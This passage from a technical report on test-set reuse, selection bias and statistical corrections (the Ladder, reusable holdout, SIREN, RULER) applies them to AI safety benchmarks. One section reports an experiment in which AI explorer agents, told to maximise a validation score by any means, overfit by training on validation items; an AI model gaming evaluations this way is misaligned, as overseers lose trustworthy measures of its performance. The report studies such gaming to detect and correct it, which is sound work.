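|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 0.34 |
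| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 0.31 |

The last column comes from a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose for a harder test set. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(\text{skill}-\text{difficulty})$. If difficulty is normally distributed with the same spread in both test sets, harder images lower $\Phi^{-1}$(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier.

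On CIFAR-10, the reduction is almost identical for the best and the weakest classifier. Harder images alone can therefore explain why strong classifiers lost fewer points, and there is no sign that heavier tuning lowered their scores on the new images. On ImageNet, the reduction is slightly larger for the best classifier than for the much older AlexNet. With AlexNet's reduction, the best classifier would have scored 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. Overfitting could explain the 1.5-point difference, but so could new images that vary more in difficulty.

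Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the choice of images changes a test set's difficulty. They built another version of the new ImageNet set from the images that labelling workers had most often matched to their category. Average accuracy on this version was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set, instead of 11.8 points lower.

They concede that reuse might have inflated every classifier's score by roughly the same amount. Their comparison could not detect this, because detecting it would require new items from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

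In competitions on the platform Kaggle, teams repeatedly check their progress against one test set, which produces a public ranking. A separate test set, used only once, determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over one hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

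Blum and Hardt examined one such competition, on predicting the quality of photographs. It had 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The public scores were based on 3,600 items and the final scores on 8,400 private ones. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, which is the opposite of what selection bias would cause, and the difference was no larger than random variation.

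These results are reassuring about ordinary tuning, but Kaggle teams have good reason to be careful. Prizes depend on scores on the private test set, so a team that overfits to the public one hurts its own chances of winning. A developer who will publish the score from the reused test set doesn't have that incentive. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit.

### Similar models make similar errors

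In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest that reuse does less harm when models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and counted two as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, but would have agreed on 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

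A test set can therefore be used to evaluate more classifiers than the standard calculation implies. By that calculation, 257,397 classifiers chosen in advance can be tested on 50,000 images before the chance that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the 85% agreement roughly quadruples this number. If we also assume that the classifiers all get the same easy images right and make independent errors on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers do not fit this assumption exactly.

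The effect on selection bias is smaller than these numbers suggest. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement means that their errors have a correlation of about 0.59, which reduces the bias by about 36% under the earlier formula. The size of the test set matters far more. With this correlation, the best of 100 equally good classifiers would look about 0.3 percentage points too accurate on 50,000 images and almost 5 points too accurate on 200.

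Mania and colleagues also measured similarity in an automated search for network designs, which does adapt to earlier results. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images. Designs this accurate would agree on 93.8% of images even if their errors were independent, so the 97.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.60, nearly the same as on ImageNet.

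Their guarantee for adaptive reuse needs a stronger condition. All the models a developer might have submitted, after any possible sequence of scores, must resemble a fairly small number of reference models. High similarity among the models the developer did submit supports this condition but doesn't prove it.

### Reacting only to clear improvements

Reuse also does less harm if developers ignore small differences in scores. Blum and Hardt turned this idea into a leaderboard algorithm called the Ladder.

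1. Choose a step size $\eta$, for example one percentage point. There is no record yet.
2. Measure the new submission's error rate on the hidden labels, but do not publish it.
3. If it beats the record by more than $\eta$, or if there is no record, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Publish the rounded figure as the new record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every submission.

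With steps of one point, submissions with error rates of 10.2%, 9.6%, 8.7%, 8.3% and 7.6% would produce published figures of 10%, 10%, 9%, 9% and 8%. A participant can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse.

The algorithm works because the record can fall only about $1/\eta$ times. This limits the number of different histories that participants can see, and therefore the number of different submissions they could make in response. With a suitable step size, the published record differs from the best submission's true error rate by at most about

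$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

ignoring constants. The number of submissions $k$ now appears only inside a logarithm, even if participants try to exploit the leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt also give a version without a preset step size, which requires a new submission to beat the record by more than the standard error of the difference between the two. They tried this version on the photo competition's 1,785 submissions, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. On the private data, the only change in the top ten was that two submissions swapped places. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth, while Kaggle's usual scoring quickly became too favourable.

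Developers may already behave like this without an algorithm. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is effectively simulating the Ladder. Recht and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for their results and the limited variety of models as another, but their data give no reason to prefer either.

The Ladder has some drawbacks for safety evaluations. If a new version is less safe than its predecessor, the Ladder publishes the predecessor's better score again. A safety benchmark would have to announce "no improvement" instead and make clear that the old score does not apply to the new version. The guarantee is weak for small test sets. For ten submissions, the expression above is about 0.10 with 12,000 items and 0.34 with 200. Participants can also get around the restriction by opening several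 accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Dwork and colleagues propose a different safeguard, the reusable holdout. An algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on a hidden test set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In the simulation with random features, this kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

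A safety benchmark could use the same method with a public practice set and a hidden official set. It would confirm a developer's practice score unless the official score differed too much. The number of answers it could give is exponential in the size of the hidden set, but only if few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the method can handle at most quadratically many "bad" hypotheses.

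### Tuning directly on the test set

New test sets and competitions provide only indirect evidence about overfitting. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured it directly by training 36,000 models. Their five benchmarks were MNIST-1D (small artificial signals based on handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and three language tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

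For each benchmark, they tested eight model architectures in 30 runs each. Every run had four steps.

1. Split the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with the last two equal in size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, including the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Train a model with each configuration and score it on the validation set and the test set.
4. Compare the test accuracy of the configuration that did best on the validation set with that of the configuration that did best on the test set.

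The difference in step 4 is the gain from tuning on the test set. It cannot be negative, because both winners come from the same 30 models. On average it equals the selection bias defined earlier. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same data, so the validation winner's test accuracy measures how well a winner does on fresh items.

The table gives the average gain over the eight architectures. For comparison, its last column shows the earlier formula's result for 30 equally good configurations with independent errors.

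| Benchmark | Test items | Runs with no gain | Average gain | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41.2% | 1.13 points | 3.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.12 points | 0.47 points |
| MRPC | 750 | 12.9% | 1.28 points | 2.7 points |
| RTE | 509 | 25.8% | 1.80 points | 4.2 points |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.62 points | 1.8 points |

The measured gains are between a quarter and a half of what the formula gives. In at least 90% of the runs with no gain, the same configuration won on both sets. One configuration was often good enough to beat the others on any reasonable sample, so chance had little effect on which one won. A larger search did not change this: with 100 configurations and 10,000 test items, one MNIST-1D architecture had no gain in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 in the main experiment.

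The gain was also small compared with the normal variation between runs. Across MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10, MRPC, RTE and CoLA, the average gain was below the standard deviation of the validation-tuned accuracy for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. The ranking of the eight architectures stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks, and on each of MRPC and CoLA only one pair of neighbours swapped places. The accuracies within each pair differed by much less than the variation between runs.

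Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is much smaller than worst-case theory implies. They encourage researchers to report openly when they have tuned on the test set, which would be clearly better than hiding it. But the gain from tuning on the test set was statistically significant for all 40 combinations, and it was not real progress. When they scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht and colleagues, the test-tuned models averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned ones 86.16%.

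Comparing the gain with variation between runs can also be misleading. Averaging more runs reduces random variation, which makes some scores too high and others too low, but it does not remove selection bias, which pushes every score in the same direction.

Rankings hold only if everyone tunes the same way. On MRPC, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.23% to 85.96% when both were tuned on the validation set. If RoBERTa's developers alone had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.13% and ranked first. Even a correct ranking may not be enough for a safety decision that depends on an absolute pass mark.

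The search in this study was also much less intensive than years of product development. Random search does not use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so the experiment involved reuse but not adaptive reuse. Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that do use earlier scores could overfit more, and that their results cover a single search, not the combined effect of many groups using one benchmark. The largest model had 142 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have. Each search targeted only accuracy, whereas a safety team may tune for many criteria at once.

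### Compressing what an AI agent learned

AI agents make it possible to study tuning that does react to scores. Unlike a human researcher, who can't forget earlier results from a test set, a new agent starts without knowing them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this difference to test whether successful tuning depends on details of the reused data.

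An agent based on Claude Opus, called the explorer, repeatedly rewrote the code for training a model and received a score on a validation set after each attempt. The eight tasks included income prediction, image classification and language modelling. Whenever the explorer set a new record, another agent summarised its approach in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent then trained a model using only this summary and the training data. One 63-token summary described an image classifier by its layers, learning rate, batch size and a few other settings.

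If the fresh agent does as well as the explorer, everything important that the explorer learned from the validation set fits into the summary. The summary has room for a good learning rate, but not for the quirks of thousands of validation items. With a 32-token summary, the fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. When the summary was empty, the fresh agent only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

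Bertran and colleagues also tested the explorer with a variant of the Ladder, in which it learned only whether each model had set a new record, not the model's score. On all eight tasks, the explorer still did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better.

They then tried to cause overfitting by giving explorers direct access to the validation items and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate held-out data. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score in all 38 of these records, but in only 6 of the other 64. A grader prompt full of special rules for individual responses should fail the same test, because a short summary would have to leave out most of the rules.

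However, this test is too coarse to detect ordinary selection bias. If the explorer scores 90%, the fresh agent can score 86% and still pass, so a bias of two or three points could go unnoticed. The explorers that overfitted also did so crudely, by training on validation items, so the test might miss subtler overfitting.

Yes-or-no feedback gives a firmer guarantee, because it limits how many different models the explorer could have produced. Suppose the explorer may submit $T$ models and the first one always sets a record. By the time of the $j$-th record, there are at most

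$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possible histories of yes and no answers. Each history leads to one model, so the number of candidates is known in advance even though the explorer adapts. The error of the $j$-th record is then at most

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta_j$. With 50 submissions, at most seven records, 5,000 items and 95% confidence overall, the limit rises from 2.4 points for the first record to 4.7 for the seventh. On the five classification tasks, the scores on validation and held-out data differed by no more than 1.9 points.

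The calculation by Bertran and colleagues also applies to a safety benchmark that gives only yes-or-no feedback, though they did not study safety benchmarks. Suppose a developer submits up to 50 chatbot versions to a hidden test of 12,000 independent prompts, and the seventh version to set a new record has a measured violation rate of 2%. Their sharper formula for yes-or-no outcomes puts the true rate below 3%. With only 200 prompts and a measured rate of 10%, the true rate could be as high as 29%.

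Both figures hold only if the developer fixes the numbers of submissions and records in advance and learns nothing else about the test items. The guarantee fails if some of the prompts were in the chatbot's training data or if the developer can read them in its server logs.

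## Correcting the reported score statistically

Bertran and colleagues calculate limits that hold for any search a developer could run with yes-or-no feedback, so the limits are much wider than the bias of an ordinary search. A team that has kept every candidate's results can instead estimate how much selection raised the winner's score and subtract that amount, without rerunning the whole tuning procedure.

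The crudest correction subtracts the selection bias given by the earlier formula. If the best of 16 weightings scores 93.75% on 200 labels, and all 16 are equally good and make independent errors, the team subtracts 3.75 points and reports 90%. But if one weighting really is 94% accurate and far ahead of the other 15, its score has almost no selection bias, and the same correction would wrongly lower it to about 90%. A better correction has to estimate from the data how much of the winner's lead is due to luck.

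### Resampling stored predictions

Bootstrap bias correction repeats the selection on many resampled copies of the data. Tsamardinos and colleagues devised it for tuning a model's settings, and *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* extends it to stacked ensembles.

1. Compute every base model's out-of-fold predictions once, and store them with the labels as a table with one row per item.
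2. Draw rows from the table at random, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the table. Some rows come up several times, and about 37% never do.
3. Fit the weights, or pick the best base model, on the drawn rows.
4. Score the result on the rows that never came up.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 100 times, and average the scores.

With ten folds, each base model trains ten times for the estimate, and only the second level, which takes little compute, runs 100 times. Nested cross-validation with ten outer and ten inner folds trains each base model 110 times.

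The method has two biases that partly cancel. Like the shortcut that cross-validates only the meta-learner, it reuses predictions from a single cross-validation run, which makes the score too favourable. But the drawn rows contain duplicates, so they hold less information than the full table, and the weights fitted to them are slightly worse than the real ones.

The corrected scores were close to those from nested cross-validation. For the best of six classifiers on the neuroblastoma data, the corrected areas under the ROC curve were 0.74, 0.85 and 0.88 for the three kinds of measurement, compared with 0.75, 0.87 and 0.88 under nesting. On synthetic data with only 50 observations, the correction gave 0.63 and nesting gave 0.61, while the chosen classifier scored 0.64 on new data. The two biases may not cancel so well elsewhere, because their sizes depend on the base models and the amount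 of data.

For fixed graders, the favourable bias disappears but the loss of information remains. With 200 labels, a bootstrap draw contains about 126 different responses, some repeated more than others, and choosing a grader on it is about as unreliable as choosing with 100 separate labels. Five-fold nested cross-validation over stored verdicts uses 160 labels to choose the grader and takes no more computation. Bootstrap bias correction therefore helps mainly when training the graders on the labels takes a lot of computation.

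### Weighting candidates by their chance of winning

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, replace the inner loop of nested cross-validation with a calculation. They start with $K$ classifiers, or $K$ settings of one classifier, and measure each one's average error $e_k$ over many random splits into training and test data. The lowest of these errors is too favourable. Their corrected estimate is a weighted mean of all of them,

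$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat P(k\text{ wins})\,e_k,$$

where the weight is the estimated probability that option $k$ would have the lowest error in a new sample of the same size. To estimate these probabilities, they treat the $K$ errors as jointly normal, centred on the observed values, with variances and correlations estimated from the splits.

Suppose two grader prompts have error rates of 8% and 10%, and the difference has a standard error of 2 points. The 8% prompt would have the lower error rate again with probability $\Phi(1)=0.84$, so the corrected error is $0.84\times 8\%+0.16\times 10\%=8.3\%$. If the standard error were half a point, the correction would be negligible.

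The weighted mean also assumes that whether a method wins on this data set is independent of how good its fitted version is. A support vector machine trained on a mislabelled patient breaks this assumption, because the bad label makes it both less accurate and less likely to win. Fixed graders satisfy the assumption because their true error does not depend on the labels.

Bernau and colleagues compared the correction with nested cross-validation on four cancer data sets of 38 to 102 patients. On the real labels, the two estimates usually differed by no more than 1.5 points on average. For seven classifiers on the colon cancer data, the lowest error was 14.2%, the weighted mean 16.3% and the nested estimate 16.4%. The correction required much less computation, since tuning a classifier with 15 possible settings over 100 splits takes 1,500 fits, and a ten-fold inner loop would add 15,000.

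When they replaced the labels with random ones, so that every method had a true error of 50%, the weighted mean was up to 3.8 points lower than the nested estimate. A short calculation shows why. Take $K$ equally good options whose scores have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the winner's score is too favourable by $\sigma m_K$ on average. The method takes the observed scores as the truth and adds new errors of the same size. The winner of this imaginary second contest has the largest sum of old and new error, which averages $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma m_K$. Both errors have the same variance, so the old one accounts for half of the sum, or

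$$\frac{\sigma m_K}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71\,\sigma m_K.$$

The correction removes only 29% of the original bias from the weighted mean, however many options there are, because it treats chance differences in the data as real. In the published averages for random labels, it removed more, between 37% and 51%.

A team choosing among many similar grader prompts is close to this worst case. For 16 equally good prompts and 200 labels, the weighted mean would still be about 2.7 points too favourable, while nesting over stored verdicts would remove the whole bias without running the grader again. The weighted mean is safer when the options clearly differ. It also has the advantage of always lying between the lowest and highest observed error, while nested estimates occasionally fall outside that range.

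Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed a correction that takes even less computation. It measures how much worse the best option overall does in each fold than the best option for that fold. This correction tends to overestimate the error, because single folds are noisy and chance especially inflates the best result in each. On random labels, it put the average error at 53% to 56%, and in some runs at 65% or 70%.

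### SIREN's shortlist and repeated splits

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed SIREN ("selection-aware inference for repeated-split evaluation"), a correction for language models whose prompts come from an automated search. It has seven steps and uses a separate set of items rather than correcting the scores from the search.

1. Run the search on development items, within a fixed budget.
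2. Freeze a shortlist of $K$ candidates. Nobody may add or edit candidates after this.
3. Score every candidate on a separate evaluation pool of $M$ items.
4. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
5. Turn the candidates' average scores on the scoring half into weights.
6. Use these weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for $R$ splits and average the results.

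Let $S_{rk}$ be candidate $k$'s average on the scoring half of split $r$, and $T_{rk}$ its average on the held-out half. The weights come from the softmax function,

$$q_{rk}=\frac{\exp(S_{rk}/\tau)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\exp(S_{r\ell}/\tau)},$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{rk}\,T_{rk}.$$

This is the expected score of a rule that deploys one candidate at random, with the weights as probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favours the best scorer. Zhang and colleagues used ten splits and $\tau=1$ in their main experiments.

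With scores between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten candidates scores 91% and the other nine score 81%, the best gets a weight of 10.9%, and the estimate is about 82%. The best candidate's weight rises to 23% at $\tau=0.1$ and to more than 99.9% at $\tau=0.01$. In the main experiments, SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist.

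### The item-level bootstrap

Each item in the pool affects the estimate in two ways. In the splits where it belongs to the held-out half, it changes the scores that go into the average. In the others, it changes the weights. Write $z_{ik}$ for candidate $k$'s score on item $i$, and $Y_r=\sum_k q_{rk}T_{rk}$ for the result of split $r$. With equal halves, softmax weights and one score per candidate and item, the contribution of item $i$ in split $r$ is

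$$\psi_{ir}=\begin{cases}2\displaystyle\sum_k q_{rk}\,(z_{ik}-T_{rk}) & \text{if } i \text{ is in the held-out half,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{2}{\tau}\displaystyle\sum_k q_{rk}\,(T_{rk}-Y_r)(z_{ik}-S_{rk}) & \text{if } i \text{ is in the scoring half.}\end{cases}$$

The lower line is the effect of selection. It is large when an item favours a candidate that does much better or worse than average on the held-out half.

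SIREN averages these contributions over the splits to get one number $\psi_i$ per item. It then subtracts the overall mean from each $\psi_i$, multiplies each difference by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution, adds up the products and divides by $M$. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of items. In each repetition, an item keeps the same multiplier for all the models and search budgets being compared, so the intervals account for their being evaluated on the same items.

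In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. One bootstrap took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 milliseconds for redrawing the items and repeating all the splits. When Zhang and colleagues always picked the single best candidate rather than using smooth weights, coverage fell to 89.8% for two candidates of slightly different quality, because the formula did not account for sudden switches from one winner to the other.

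With 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, an ordinary interval around the winner's score was wide enough but centred too high. It contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval lay above the true value.

SIREN's intervals treat the shortlist as fixed, so they do not account for the possibility that a second search, on other development items, would have produced better or worse candidates.

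### The gap between the winner and SIREN's reference

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, with eleven open-weight models and four search budgets. They used random search and DSPy, a program that writes and tests prompts automatically. The searches used 100 questions and produced shortlists of ten candidates for random search and six for DSPy. The evaluation pools had 1,251 Math and 1,101 Law questions.

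The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between a common reference value and the scores from three reporting methods. One method picks the best candidate on the evaluation pool and reports its score on the same pool. Another picks the best candidate on half of the pool and scores it on the other half, over ten splits.

| Subject and search | Winner, same questions | Winner, held-out half | SIREN |
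|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These figures don't show that selection bias inflated the winner's score by up to three points. The reference value comes from applying SIREN's own soft rule to 100,000 random splits of the same table of scores. SIREN does the same calculation with ten splits, so its result was very likely to be close to the reference. The other two methods always choose a single winner, which usually scores higher than a weighted average of the whole shortlist.

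The held-out column separates the two effects. Its winners are scored only on questions that were not used to choose them, so their scores contain no selection bias. For Math with random search, these scores are still 2.25 points above the reference, so at least that much of the 3.06-point gap must come from the difference in targets.

For Qwen2.5-7B on Math, with random search and the smallest budget, the winning prompt scored 32.4% on the reused questions and 32.3% on held-out ones, while SIREN's figure was 21.3%. A developer who deploys the winning prompt should expect an accuracy of about 32%, so SIREN's figure is 11 points too low for that purpose. It would be accurate for a developer who picked almost at random from the shortlist.

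Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target. Across all 176 combinations of subject, search, model and budget, the average error was 0.22 points for the reused-question winner and 0.24 for SIREN. Both correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 cases. The winner's 0.22-point error is entirely optimistic and probably understates its selection bias, because the comparison redraws questions from the observed table and takes each new winner's score in that table as its true value. The same shortcut limits the weighted mean of Bernau and colleagues. If the candidates were all equally good, the true bias would be about 0.75 points.

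The separate simulations show SIREN's correction more directly. All candidates had the same true accuracy of about 60%, so the true value was the same for their weighted average as for the best candidate. On 500 items, the best of three candidates scored 1.5 points too high, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. SIREN's bias was at most about 0.3 points.

### SIREN and nested cross-validation

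Nested cross-validation estimates how well the search's chosen prompt performs on average when the whole search runs again on new development data. SIREN estimates how well a soft choice from an existing shortlist performs. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on Law questions, using one model (Qwen3-8B) and the smallest random-search budget.

They divided the 1,101 questions into five outer folds. For each fold, they took 100 of the remaining questions for the search and another 200 for SIREN. They ran the full search four times per fold with different random seeds, for 20 runs in total. They froze the chosen prompt, the shortlist and SIREN's weights before looking at the outer fold's scores.

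| Quantity | Questions used for the score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chosen by the search (nested cross-validation) | Outer fold | 32.38% |
| SIREN's estimate | SIREN's 200 questions | 32.69% |
| SIREN's soft choice | Outer fold | 32.03% |

SIREN's estimate was only 0.31 points above the nested one because two differences partly cancelled. The estimate was 0.66 points higher than the accuracy the soft choice achieved on the outer fold, but the soft choice was 0.35 points worse than the search's own prompt. The 0.66-point gap is the fair test of SIREN. An accuracy of 32% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a single experiment of this size cannot show whether the gap is due to bias or chance.

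SIREN's advantage is that it takes less compute than repeating the search. After one search, it needs only each shortlisted prompt's answers on the evaluation pool and some arithmetic. A team that wants to know how its search would do on new development data still has to run the search several times. If the team only wants to score the prompt it will deploy, it can test that prompt on the separate pool, provided it has not used the pool to choose the prompt. SIREN is useful when the team wants to use the pool both to choose among the shortlisted prompts and to report a score, and even then the team should use a temperature that matches how it will actually choose.

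### RULER's adjustment for a leaderboard

Readers of a public leaderboard often select a model themselves by looking at the one in first place. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much this selection raises the score at each rank. Their report format, RULER, combines these adjustments with measures of the ranking's uncertainty.

The calculation starts from a table with $N$ tasks and every model's result on each. It draws $m$ tasks with replacement, ranks the models on this smaller sample, and notes how far the model at rank $k$ exceeds its own score on the full table. A model that reaches first place in a small sample usually had some luck there, and the full table shows how much. After $D$ draws, the adjustment for rank $k$ is

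$$\hat b(k)=\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(s^{(d)}_{j_d(k)}-s_{j_d(k)}\right),$$

where $j_d(k)$ is the model at rank $k$ in draw $d$, $s^{(d)}$ is its score in that draw and $s$ its score on the full table. The factor $\sqrt{m/N}$ is there because smaller samples are noisier, and luck shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

One example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. In a snapshot with 173 entries and 500 tasks, two entries shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, rounded down, which is 268 tasks. The adjustment came to 0.90 points, which means that the winner of a 268-task sample scored about 1.23 points higher on that sample than on all 500 tasks. Subtracting 0.90 gives 78.3% for both leaders.

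The reason for drawing fewer than $N$ tasks follows from the calculation for Bernau and colleagues' weighted mean. When models are equally good, their differences on the full table are pure luck, but the resampling takes them as real. Smaller samples add more new noise, so these false differences matter less. If the old error has variance $\sigma^2$, the new one has variance $\sigma^2N/m$, and its share of the winner's total error grows accordingly. After rescaling, the expected adjustment is

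$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+m}}$$

times the true selection bias. With $m=N$, this is 71%. With 268 of 500 tasks, it is 81%. Xu and colleagues simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by only half a point, and the correction cut the winner's bias from 1.23 to 0.22 points, a reduction of 82%.

Small samples make RULER subtract too much when one model is clearly better. In another simulation with 500 tasks, the models had true accuracies of 50% and 60%. The better one almost always won, so the true selection bias was below 0.01 points, but RULER still subtracted 0.18. With samples of 41 tasks, it subtracted 0.82. Xu and colleagues tried a range of sample sizes on artificial leaderboards and found that $N^{0.9}$ was never far from the best choice unless all the models were tied.

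### First-place adjustments on 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service, instruction following and answer quality. The adjustments for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than one point. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | First place, raw | First place, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
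| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83% | 77.29% |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21% | 82.01% |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% |

The two customer-service tests, Tau2 Telecom and Tau2 Retail, have the same number of tasks and models, but the adjustment is about 0.2 points for Telecom and 2.2 for Retail. The leader in Telecom is well ahead and close to the maximum score, whereas several models in Retail have similar scores, so luck has more influence on which one comes first.

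To check the adjustments, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustments on one half, then scored the same models on the other. First-place scores on the ranking half were too high by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and off by 0.73 points after adjustment. For ranks two to five, the errors fell by about half. The selection bias in this test is about 1.4 times larger than on the full leaderboard because each ranking uses only half the tasks.

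In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true accuracies were known, the correction reduced the average bias in the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The root-mean-square error fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the systematic error but can't be used to determine whether a particular winner was unusually lucky, so an adjusted score needs an error bar as much as a raw score does.

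The same arithmetic applies to safety benchmarks, although Xu and colleagues did not study them. On a benchmark the size of AILuminate, with 12,000 independent prompts and a true violation rate of 2%, the safest-looking of 100 equally safe chatbots would appear only about 0.3 percentage points too safe. With 200 prompts, the normal approximation gives a bias of about 2.5 points, which is more than the entire violation rate. The approximation breaks down here because a measured rate cannot fall below zero. The safest-looking chatbot would probably have no recorded violations, and resampling its results would not reveal the bias, because every sample would also contain none.

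### The records a correction needs

Every method in this family needs a record of all the candidates, including the rejected ones. RULER needs each model's result on each task, since averages don't show which models fail on the same tasks. It also assumes the list of models is complete. If a developer privately tests 27 versions and publishes only the best, the other 26 are missing from the leaderboard, and the adjustment will usually be too small. A safety team has the same problem if it discards the verdicts from its rejected grader prompts.

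The items must also be comparable, because the calculations treat them as independent draws from one population and compare all candidates on the same draws. Here too, variants of one harmful request must stay together, so the resampling should draw each request with all its variants. Xu and colleagues tried resampling whole code repositories for SWE-bench Verified and got nearly the same adjustment, but they note that other benchmarks, such as Tau2 Telecom, may be more sensitive to this choice. If the benchmark replaced its prompts between two versions of a chatbot, the two versions' scores do not belong in one table without further adjustment.

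The hardest condition to meet is that the candidates must not have been written in response to the data used to score them. Resampling can repeat the choice among finished candidates but not the writing of them, because the stored results don't include the candidates their author would have written after reading other responses. The third version of the grader prompt discussed earlier scored 95% on 200 development responses and 91% on fresh ones, because its author had added rules for individual mistakes. It beats the earlier versions in most resamples of the development responses, so bootstrap bias correction, the weighted mean and RULER would all leave its score close to 95%.

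A team can meet this condition in two ways. It can follow SIREN's rule that the evaluation pool must not have influenced any candidate, which requires labels kept out of the search, or it can explicitly model how the pool influenced the candidates. If a program wrote the prompts, the team can rerun it on resampled data, though these methods were meant to avoid such reruns. If the developers received only yes-or-no answers, the team can count the possible histories, as Bertran and colleagues did. Nobody has such a model for people who read individual responses and revised their prompts. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. Such search includes self-improvement loops, in which an AI system revises itself after each score.

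A statistical correction also assumes the labels are correct. If a panel of graders wrongly passes the same disguised request every time, all the resamples contain the mistake, and the correction does not remove it. Xu and colleagues likewise exclude errors from contaminated training data and from rerunning the judges.

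## Small test sets, long tuning loops and many criteria

The studies that found little harm from reusing a test set mostly had thousands of test items and ranked models by a single score. Safety evaluations often have far fewer items and report several scores. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines eight test suites, including XSTest with 250 prompts, StrongREJECT with 313, HarmBench with 400 and AdvBench with 520. For comparison, ImageNet classifiers are evaluated on 50,000 images.

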